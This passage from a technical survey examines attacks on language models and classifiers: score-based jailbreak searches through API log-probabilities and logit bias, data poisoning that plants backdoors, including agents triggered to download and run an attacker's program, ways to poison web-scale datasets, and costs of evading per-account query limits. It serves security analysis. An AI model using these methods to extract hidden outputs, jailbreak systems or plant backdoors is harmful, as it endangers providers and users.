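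Guo and colleagues' own method counts how often each word position has been involved in a successful label change. After enough queries, these counts roughly replace the importance ranking that TextFooler gets from scores. The method also estimates how good each candidate is before sending it, using a sentence encoder, a grammar checker and GPT-2 on the attacker's machine. Rejecting a candidate at this stage uses no queries. Guo and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

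### Getting scores from a language model API

A generative model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than for a short list of labels. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called *log-probabilities* or *logprobs*. An attacker who wants a particular answer can add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and search for a prompt that raises the total.

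The difficulty is that the wanted token is rarely among the most likely ones, at least at first. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned only the top five. But it also had an option called *logit bias*, which lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. It adds a constant *b* to a token's *logit*, the raw number from which the model computes the probability. By adding a large enough bias, an attacker could push any token into the top five, read its distorted probability *q*, and calculate the true probability *p*:

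$$p = \frac{q}{e^{b}(1 - q) + q}$$

For example, if a token appears with a probability of 0.523 after a bias of 7, its true probability is about 0.001.

Hayase and colleagues used this method to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI text-completion model, produce exact harmful sentences. This is harder than getting the model to comply with a request, because any other wording counts as a failure. They tried to elicit 574 sentences, spending up to $1 on each.

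With at most 10 cents per sentence, Hayase and colleagues succeeded on 79.6% of the sentences, and with at most 20 cents, on 86.0%. The whole experiment cost $80, or about 14 cents per sentence. The starting prompt alone was enough for 28% of the sentences, before any search. When they started from random text instead, they succeeded on only 2 of the first 20. Long sentences were harder, but a rerun with longer prompts and a $2 budget succeeded on all 39 long sentences that had failed.

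The attacker used a local proxy model, Mistral 7B, to reduce the cost of querying OpenAI. In each round, the attacker scored many candidate prompts on the proxy and sent only the most promising to OpenAI. Hayase and colleagues considered this version of Mistral unsuitable for building a transfer attack because it had no safety training, but here it only had to predict roughly which changes were worth paying to test.

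In their tests on open models, prompts built entirely on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model never made the 7-billion-parameter version produce the exact sentence. When the same proxy instead guided a search that queried the 7-billion-parameter target, the success rate was 38.8%. A failed transfer test therefore doesn't show that a proxy is useless to an attacker who can also query the target. The search on the 7-billion-parameter model had nearly 400 times the query budget of the search on GPT-3.5.

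### PAL: a thousand queries or twenty

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) used the same two API features for jailbreaks. Their proxy, Vicuna-7B, both screened candidates and supplied gradients. In some experiments they also trained the proxy on the target's answers during the attack, a small-scale form of extraction.

The PAL evaluation used 50 harmful requests and allowed up to 25,000 queries for each. Two of the researchers read the answers and counted only those that were clearly harmful and could help someone carry out the request. They compared PAL with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which needs only the text of the target's answers. In TAP, one language model writes and revises the prompts while another, GPT-4, rates the answers. The table also includes a version of PAL without a proxy. Query numbers are averages over successful attacks, and costs are estimates in January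 2024 prices that include running the other models.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Queries | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | PAL | 78% | 1,700 | $0.24 |
| | PAL, proxy trained during attack | 84% | 2,800 | $0.40 |
| | TAP | 80% | 23 | $1.34 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | PAL | 70% | 3,700 | $0.53 |
| | PAL, proxy trained during attack | 74% | 6,100 | $0.88 |
| | TAP | 58% | 29 | $1.68 |
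| Llama-2-7B | PAL | 48% | 10,700 | $1.54 |
| | PAL, proxy trained during attack | 42% | 13,400 | $1.93 |
| | PAL without a proxy | 26% | – | $0.60 |
| | TAP | 4% | 66 | $3.85 |

Sitawarin and colleagues treated Llama-2-7B, an open model, as if it were behind OpenAI's API. With 50 requests, the gap between 80% and 84% is two requests, so small differences mean little. The TAP results for two of the targets also come from an earlier paper with a slightly different rule for counting successes.

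TAP is an exception to the pattern that attackers need more queries when they can't see scores. It needs only a few dozen because a language model makes informed revisions and GPT-4's ratings replace the missing scores. But each query costs the attacker about 6 cents, compared with about 0.014 cents for PAL. A limit of 100 queries would stop nearly all of PAL's attacks and hardly affect TAP. An attacker with little money but no query limit would prefer PAL.

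Training the proxy during the attack took extra resources without a clear benefit. The success rate rose by 4 to 6 points on the GPT-3.5 models and fell by 6 on Llama-2-7B. With only 50 requests, changes this small could be due to chance.

Gradients also mattered less than one might expect. Sitawarin and colleagues improved the 2023 suffix search and ran it on Llama-2-7B with full access to the weights. After 1,000 steps, the model began its reply with the exact words they wanted for 94% of requests. A version without gradients, which picked candidates at random and kept those with the best loss, reached 78%, compared with 56% for the original gradient-based search. Hayase and colleagues similarly found that a search without gradients on Vicuna-7B was about 30% more efficient than the original, though adding gradients to their improved search made it better still. An attacker who can see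 exact scores therefore already has much of the benefit of white-box access for these attacks.

### Which outputs providers return

Around September 2023, according to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which customers could use to score a wanted answer directly. Both attacks then combined logit bias with the top-five list. This method stopped working in March 2024, when OpenAI changed the API so that the bias no longer affected the probabilities in that list.

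An attacker could still get the number in a more roundabout way, because the bias continued to affect which token the model chose. If the model always picks the most likely token, the attacker can look for the smallest bias *β* that makes it pick the wanted one. At that point the two tokens are tied, so

$$\log p_{\text{wanted}} = \log p_{\text{top}} - \beta$$

where *p*ₜₒₚ is the probability of the token the model would normally pick. To find *β*, the attacker tries the middle of the possible range, sees which token comes out, and discards half of the range each time. If *β* lies between 0 and 32, it takes 15 queries to find it to within 0.001. Each further decimal place costs only three or four more.

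*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) states the general result. An attacker can find a token's log-probability to precision *ε* in a number of queries proportional to log(1/*ε*), provided the API offers logit bias, the option of always choosing the most likely token, and the log-probability of that token. In 2025 the paper gave OpenAI's API as an example that met all three conditions. The paper's formula has a plus sign before the bias *β*, but the sign should be a minus, because a less likely token needs a larger bias to become the most likely. The paper's own aim is to recover hidden prompts from a model's outputs.

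Other companies never offered these outputs or offered them only in some products. In early 2024, Sitawarin and colleagues found the following:

| API | Log-probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Top five | Yes |
| Google PaLM 2 | Top five | Yes |
| Google Gemini | No | No |
| Anthropic | No | No |
| Cohere Generate | All tokens | Yes |
| Cohere Chat | No | No |
| GooseAI | All tokens | Yes |
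| Together AI | No | No |

The table records past API behavior and doesn't cover these companies' newer models. Google and Cohere each had one API with both features and another with neither, and OpenAI changed its outputs twice in about six months. A threat model should therefore list the outputs an API returns instead of just specifying "API access".

### What hiding the probabilities achieves

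Removing both log-probabilities and logit bias would have stopped the attacks on GPT-3.5 as Hayase, Sitawarin and their colleagues built them. Sitawarin and colleagues consider this defense but note that it would make the API much less useful to customers and wouldn't stop attacks like TAP.

Removing only logit bias or only log-probabilities protects less than removing both. Without logit bias, an attacker can still read the wanted token's probability whenever the API returns it. Without log-probabilities, they can still search for *β*, which measures how far the wanted token is behind the most likely one, and try to lower it directly.

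Small random errors in the scores don't do much to protect a model either. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct already returned slightly different log-probabilities when Hayase and colleagues repeated the same query. The total log-probability of one eight-token answer had a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst candidates in their search usually differed by at least 3. A provider would have to add far more noise to hide differences of that size, and an attacker could average it out by repeating queries.

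Hiding the scores helps a provider more when the model resists attacks that use only its text output. On Llama-2-7B, the text-only attack TAP succeeded on 4% of requests and the score-based attack PAL on 48%, so hiding the scores would have made a large difference against these two attacks. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, TAP succeeded about as often as PAL, so hiding the scores would have made almost no difference. A developer can measure the benefit by running both kinds of attack on the same model, but a better text-only attack could later reduce it.

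For classifiers, hiding the scores mainly increases the number of queries an attacker needs to rewrite an individual text. It offers less protection against a universal trigger, because the attacker can estimate how well the trigger works by counting labels over a sample of texts. It offers none against a trigger that was found on another model and already transfers to the target. A provider that hides probabilities in its main API may also expose similar information elsewhere. For example, a fine-tuning interface can return the model's loss on examples the customer supplies.

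## Triggers planted by writing into the training data

An attacker who can add text to the training data can create a new weakness in a model, rather than exploiting one that a trained model already has, as the trigger "nobody" does on SNLI. The attacker writes examples that pair a chosen phrase with a chosen behaviour, and the model learns the connection when the developer trains it on them. This attack is called data poisoning, and a planted trigger is called a *backdoor*.

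The attacker needs write access to some of the training data and, later, a way to get the trigger into the model's input. They don't need the model's weights or gradients, and they don't have to search for a trigger. However, they can't experiment like an attacker who does search, who can test thousands of words in an afternoon. They have to poison the data before training starts and can't check the result until the developer releases the model.

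### Fifty examples in a sentiment classifier

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) planted triggers in a classifier of film reviews. They added 50 examples to a training set of 67,439, or about 0.07%. Each was a negative sentence that contained a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film, but was labelled "positive". After training, the model labelled all 100 negative test sentences containing the phrase as positive, and the same happened with two other phrases. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 94.8% by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

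This attacker must control the labels as well as the texts, but may never need to send the model anything. If the trigger is the name of a product, ordinary customers will type it into their reviews.

A developer who suspects that a phrase is a trigger can search the training set for it, so Wallace, Zhao and colleagues also built examples that never mention the phrase. Adding 50 of these made the model mislabel 49% of the James Bond sentences. An attacker who leaves the phrase visible needs only write access to the training data. To hide it, the attacker also needs some knowledge of the target's dataset and architecture, and has to search for suitable words using gradients from models they have trained themselves.

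The concealed examples were hard to find. When the researchers ranked the full training sentences by how improbable they were as English, the top 622 (about 9%) included only 18 of the 50.

### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Chat models first learn from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pre-training. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which for large models would mean writing a lot of text.

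Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes with half as much text and with twice as much. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

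The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | One poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
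| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have to supply about 155,000 documents of this length.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

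Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the text. If each token has a probability of 1/20 given the ones before it, the perplexity is 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly broken down.

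With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250-document attack worked on the largest model even though that model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The near-constant number could still vary somewhat, since the study tested only three quantities of poisoned documents. The charts in Anthropic's summary show the gibberish starting after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model and after 100 to 125 in the two largest, so if anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer. With 250 documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest effect, an increase of about 240 compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest.

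### Counts and shares

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which comes after pre-training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the dependence on *n* is clearly weak.

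The number of examples an attacker needs does depend on choices the attacker can't see. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's API to switch from English to German after a trigger, reaching 80% success took 20 to 90 examples, depending on how strongly each training step changed the model.

One likely reason for the near-constant count is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a mathematical account based on a very simple network, in which the trigger has to become stronger as the poisoned share *π* shrinks. The required strength is proportional to *π*^(−1/2) if the network can't learn new features and to *π*^(−1/4) if it can. Going from 12 billion to 260 billion training tokens, the first and last rows of the table above, cuts the share by a factor of about 22, so the trigger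 would have to be 4.7 times as strong without feature learning and 2.2 times as strong with it. The theory thus explains why dilution protects less than expected, but it doesn't predict that dilution has no effect.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of that share. A threat model for poisoning should therefore specify whether the attacker wants a hidden trigger or general damage, because a larger training set helps only against general damage.

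### Harder behaviours and later training

Making a model write gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training.

They did run a small simulation of such training with the backdoor that switches a model to German. After fine-tuning on German questions with English answers, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, almost stopped switching. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the rate of switching below 30%. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples that way.

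Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a dangerous behaviour and a full training process together. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training text and used clean data for the later stages (fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning).

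They tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a folder path, which the victim's computer supplies. The table shows how often the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task, with 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned.

| Parameters | Ordinary string | Rare string |
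|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the ordinary trigger string was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary tests matched those of clean models.

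Counting a task as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If every task had the same chance of success, a rate of 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. The true averages are somewhat higher because tasks differ, but the attack may well fail against a victim who encounters the trigger only once.

The attacker also had to write far more text for these results than in the 2025 experiment. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents. The attack still had some success on the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is only slightly more than the 250 documents contained. This result is less certain, though, because Hu and colleagues trained just one model for each setting at these lower shares. Larger models were easier to poison, but because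 all three trained on the same amount of text, the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the training set grows.

In fine-tuning, a hidden action can take more examples to plant than the simpler behaviours did. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant one in an agent with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Complicated triggers also require more examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), models trained on 10,000 examples usually failed to learn a trigger made of ten separate strings.

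The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured before any later training. A threat model for a different behaviour needs a separate figure.

### Can outsiders write to a web-scale dataset?

All these experiments put the poisoned texts directly into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied whether an outsider could get such texts into two kinds of dataset.

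Some training datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy listed domains that have lapsed. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets, mostly of images with captions, and estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for no more than $60 a year. In a dataset of about 400 million images, that is about 40,000 images. The attacker can change the images but not the captions. In a simulation on the researchers' own computers, altering 1,000 images (0.00025% of that dataset) made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

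The second kind is a regular snapshot of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that copy. The attacker only needs to be able to edit the site and have a good estimate of when the snapshot will be taken, which Wikipedia's published information allowed. The researchers estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below this. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that the 6.5% would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pre-training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share of their largest model's training text that 250 documents took up.

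Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains but didn't alter any data. They returned an error to every request for an image and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the first method on two of the collections and found none. Cruder poisoning has happened where users supply the data directly, as in the attacks on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot that Wallace, Zhao and colleagues mention.

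Getting a text onto the web doesn't guarantee that a model will train on it. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that many developers score texts for quality and keep only the better ones, a step that earlier poisoning studies mostly skipped. If one poisoned page in a hundred gets through, an attacker who needs 250 must publish 25,000. The pass rate would probably be lower for random gibberish and higher for fluent prose. Anthropic considers access to the training set a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

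### Secrecy restricts reading, not writing

Reading and writing come apart in practice, depending on where the data come from.

| Training data | Can an outsider read them? | Can an outsider write to them? |
|---|---|---|
| A finished public file, such as SNLI | Yes | No, unless they can replace the file |
| A public list of web addresses | Yes | Yes, by taking over a listed site |
| A secret selection from the public web | Only as scattered web pages | Yes, but without knowing which pages the developer will use |
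| Private records | No | Only if they supply records, for example as a customer or contractor |

Keeping a web-based training set secret makes it harder to copy or search for artefacts. But the attack in the agent experiment worked without any knowledge of the rest of the data, the architecture or the later training. Secrecy does make an attacker somewhat less certain of success, because both of Carlini and colleagues' methods relied on published information about what the dataset would contain or when the snapshot would happen. Without that information, an attacker has to publish more pages without knowing whether they will be included.

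To limit who can write to the training set, a developer has to control what enters it. If a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, its maintainer can publish a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Users can then discard any file that no longer matches. The maintainers of six of the ten collections adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The check also discards some good data. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

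## What access deployed systems give

Each attack described so far needs a particular kind of access, which a researcher can grant in an experiment. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems to find out how often companies give outsiders that access.

### Who answered the survey

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn messages and online groups for AI practitioners. Participants were anonymous and unpaid. The researchers wanted people who handle models or data directly, so they didn't share the questionnaire with people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The results therefore leave out companies that only build on someone else's chat model.

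Seventy of the 271 participants skipped part of the questionnaire. Grosse and colleagues kept the answers they did give and generally calculated percentages from all 271, so missing answers lower most of the figures. For example, 32.8% of the whole sample let outsiders send queries and see the outputs, but the share was about 44% among the 203 people who answered all four questions about access.

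The survey covers all kinds of AI, and many of the systems were probably not language models. Only 51.7% of participants had models in production, so some of the other answers must describe systems that hadn't launched yet. About three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and these participants volunteered through LinkedIn and Slack groups.

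### What outsiders could reach

| What third parties could access | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries, but not outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the model's weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| At least one answer missing | 25.1% |

Third parties could access the training data according to 6.6% of participants, and the model itself according to 7.7%. White-box evasion requires both the model's weights and the ability to submit inputs to the running system, and only 4.1% of cases met these conditions. Without the requirement for weights, the share rose to 34.6%. Extraction was possible in 35.3% of cases, although some of those companies had already made the model available, so an attacker would not need to extract it.

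In 7.4% of cases, an attacker can query the model but can't see its outputs, so they can't tell whether a trigger worked. They would have to build the trigger on another model and rely on it transferring. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on such attacks.

The survey probably understates what a determined attacker can reach. Grosse and colleagues used "third party" to mean anyone at all, and they counted a company's clients as insiders. For each part of the system, participants could choose "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". A participant whose company sells API access to registered customers could reasonably choose "under access control", even though an attacker can often register as a customer. The published results give no separate figures for that answer.

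The survey also doesn't distinguish systems that return confidence scores from those that return only labels. Grosse and colleagues had planned to ask whether companies hide the scores, but dropped the question after trial runs because it didn't suit systems without fixed labels.

### How many queries companies allowed

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a third party could make and compared the answers with what published attacks listed in two earlier reviews require.

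| Queries | Participants who allowed this many | Evasion papers that needed this many | Extraction papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Attacks in two thirds of the papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of participants set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly study query numbers that are rare in practice. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also fits within any higher limit, and 24.1% of participants allow more than 1,000.

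Grosse and colleagues estimate in their conclusion that an evasion attack with fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems. The lower figure covers systems that allow at least 100 queries, and the higher one adds those that allow some queries but fewer than 100.

The question covered the entire time the model is available, so a limit of 100 queries is very tight. BERT-Attack, which needed about 16 queries for each SNLI pair, could rewrite only about six pairs before reaching it. A 50,000-query search for a universal trigger would be possible with the 16.7% of participants who allow more than 100,000 queries or set no limit, and with some of the 7.4% in the next bracket down.

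The 36.5% listed as allowing no queries may allow a few. The printed questionnaire has no "none" option, and its lowest answer is "<10". Elsewhere, Grosse and colleagues mention three groups with fewer than ten queries that together make up 26.3% of participants. The "under 100" row contains only 15.5%, so it can't include all of these people, and the "none" row probably consists of those who chose "<10". This matters because an attacker with a finished trigger needs only one query.

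### Poisoning and public data

The assumptions about poisoning also look too strong at first. Grosse and colleagues rely on an earlier review of poisoning research. In 13 of the 16 papers it covers on lowering a model's general accuracy, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In 20 of the 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered 10% to 30%, and in the rest the attacker altered less.

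Few participants gave third parties access to their training data, but the question didn't distinguish read access from write access. The share of data from public sources is a better guide to where an attacker could add or change data, though it includes public files that are already finished. That share was zero for 30.3% of participants and below 10% for another 20.4%, while 20.7% didn't answer. Just under half of the whole sample therefore used some public data or didn't know whether they did.

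An attacker can poison training data at its source even if the final dataset is private. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, about 17% got more than half of it from public sources, while 47.1% used no public data.

Grosse and colleagues report that companies rarely take 10% to 30% of their data from public sources, the range researchers study most. The questionnaire may have contributed to this result, because its printed options skip from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a participant with 20% public data had no correct answer.

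These large shares matter less for text models. The sentiment backdoor described earlier took only 50 examples, about 0.07% of the training set. A company that takes even 1% of its training text from pages that strangers can edit could be exposed to an attack of that size.

### Is research too generous to attackers?

Grosse and colleagues conclude that "research is often too generous with the attacker", because it assumes access that companies seldom give. But somewhere in their sample, they found the conditions for each of the six types of attack they checked: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, extraction and two kinds that reveal information about the training data.

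A paper that assumes the attacker has the weights describes few of the surveyed systems, so its success rate is a poor estimate of the risk to a typical company. But an attacker who can choose among many companies can target one of the few that are exposed this way. In this sample alone, 4.1% of cases, or about 11 systems, met the conditions for white-box evasion.

Among attacks on text, the criticism applies to gradient searches and to universal triggers that take tens of thousands of queries to find, but hardly to rewriting a short text, which can take fewer than 20 queries, or to planting a backdoor with a few dozen examples.

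Companies don't seem to restrict access mainly for security reasons. Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's knowledge of AI security and the access their system gave. They suggest that the business model or industry may matter more, but did not test this.

### General-purpose APIs and open weights since 2023

By 2023, companies that kept their models secret had often built them from models that others could also obtain. In Grosse and colleagues' sample, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned a third-party model, and 24.3% used no third-party models. If the original model has open weights, an attacker can download the same starting point, which made extraction much easier in the experiments with BERT. A participant could therefore truthfully answer that their fine-tuned model was "not accessible at all" even though most of what it had learned came from publicly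 available weights.

When a product is built on a general-purpose API, an attacker can buy access to the same underlying model and test prompts there. The product's own query limit doesn't apply until the attacker uses the resulting prompts on the product. The attacker still has to guess the product's hidden instructions and filters.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. If so, anyone can download a model that learned partly from closed ones and try it as a proxy for them.

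A provider may not know who is querying its model. In a 2026 US government advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies, NSA, CISA and the FBI say the companies they accuse send requests through developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers that hide details about the user. If one route closes, the companies' software automatically switches to another. OpenAI had described similar routes in a February 2026 letter to US lawmakers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. These descriptions come from the accusing companies and their government, but they agree that blocking one account or one country doesn't reliably keep a customer out.

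Some operators give access unintentionally. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), a study of language models that organisations host themselves, found widespread unauthorised access and model disclosure. An operator who doesn't know about such access would report none in a survey. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their figures cover only the channels that participants knew about.

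Customers can sometimes get output that a provider withholds. Some chat models reason in hidden text before they answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign, under way by early July, to extract this reasoning. The operators got it by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. A threat model based on the API's documentation would have listed that text as unavailable.

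### One classifier, four deployments

Suppose an online shop has fine-tuned a public BERT model on its own records to classify product reviews as genuine or fake, and wants to offer the classifier to other shops. An attacker wants fake reviews to pass as genuine.

The table compares four ways to offer the classifier. The costs are rough estimates based on a price of $1 per 1,000 queries, a 50,000-query search for a universal trigger and a proxy trained on 67,000 answers, as in the earlier experiments on other classifiers. They leave out the attacker's time.

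| Deployment | Attacks that remain possible | Rough cost to the attacker | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Gradient searches, with or without real reviews, and every attack that only needs queries | Less than an hour on one GPU for a trigger | Income from queries, any view of how people use the model, and the option of withdrawing it |
| API with scores | Rewriting single reviews, searching for a trigger, training a proxy | About $1 or less per rewritten review, $50 for a trigger, $67 for a proxy | Outside tests of the weights, and customers who can't send their data to another company |
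| API with labels only | Trigger searches and proxies; rewriting becomes harder | $50 for a trigger, $67 for a proxy, perhaps $10 per rewritten review | Scores as well, which customers need to pick out doubtful reviews for a person to check |
| Labels only, 100 queries per account | Testing finished triggers with one account; trigger searches and proxies with many | Under $1 with one account, about $190 for a trigger with 500 accounts | Any customer with more than 100 reviews, unless the shop makes exceptions |

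If the shop publishes the weights, the attack takes almost no resources and the shop can't see it happening. An attacker who has no reviews can make up examples, as MINIMAL did for film reviews. If the shop offers only an API, the attacker loses access to the gradients but still has several options that take few resources. RAND's security guide *Model Extraction* calls extraction relatively easy when there are no access controls or query limits.

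Hiding the scores mainly protects against attacks on single reviews, because an attacker can still search for triggers or train a proxy using only the labels. The $10 figure for rewriting a review allows for 10,000 queries, but it is only a guess because the number of queries needed varies greatly with the method and the length of the text.

A limit of 100 queries stops an attacker with one account from running a broad trigger search or training a useful proxy. The attacker can still test 20 triggers built on other models, with five fake reviews for each. If the classifier normally catches 90% of fakes, a useless trigger has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting at least four of the five reviews through, while a trigger that works 95% of the time has about a 98% chance. The queries would cost 10 cents, but the attacker needs at least one trigger that transfers to the classifier.

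The attacker may be able to get the classifier's labels from the shop's website instead of the API. If the shop publishes the reviews that its classifier accepts and hides the others, anyone who posts a review can learn its label. The API's query limit doesn't cover these posts, so the shop would have to limit them separately or delay its decisions on reviews.

None of the four deployments prevents poisoning. If the shop later retrains the classifier on reviews from its website, its customers can write part of the next training set, no matter how few queries the API allows.

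### Limits per account when accounts are cheap

An attacker who reaches the limit can open another account. The total cost is roughly

$$C = Q\,c + \frac{Q}{L}\cdot\frac{v}{s}$$

where *Q* is the number of queries, *c* the price per query, *L* the limit per account, *v* the price of verifying an account and *s* the share of verification attempts that succeed. The formula assumes that the attacker pays for failed attempts too.

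Many websites verify a new account by sending a code to a phone number. Vendors with large collections of SIM cards openly sell these verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices over the year to July 2025 of $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buying one requires photo ID. In the researchers' tests, verifying fake US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another.

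A 50,000-query trigger search under the shop's limit takes 500 accounts. The table shows the total cost with different limits, prices and success rates.

| Limit per account | Price per verification | Success rate | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | $50 |
| 100 | $0.26 (US) | 90% | 500 | $194 |
| 100 | $0.26 (US) | 21% | 500 | $669 |
| 100 | $4.93 (Japan) | 90% | 500 | $2,789 |
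| 10 | $0.26 (US) | 90% | 5,000 | $1,494 |

With a reliable US vendor, the limit roughly quadruples the cost, but $194 would deter few people who sell fake reviews for a living. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because the attacker also needs software to run the accounts and separate internet addresses so that they look unrelated. Requiring a separate payment card or identity document for each account would probably raise the price further. If each account cost $20, the same search would cost about $10,000. But the requirement would also drive away honest customers who don't want to show a document just to try a review checker.

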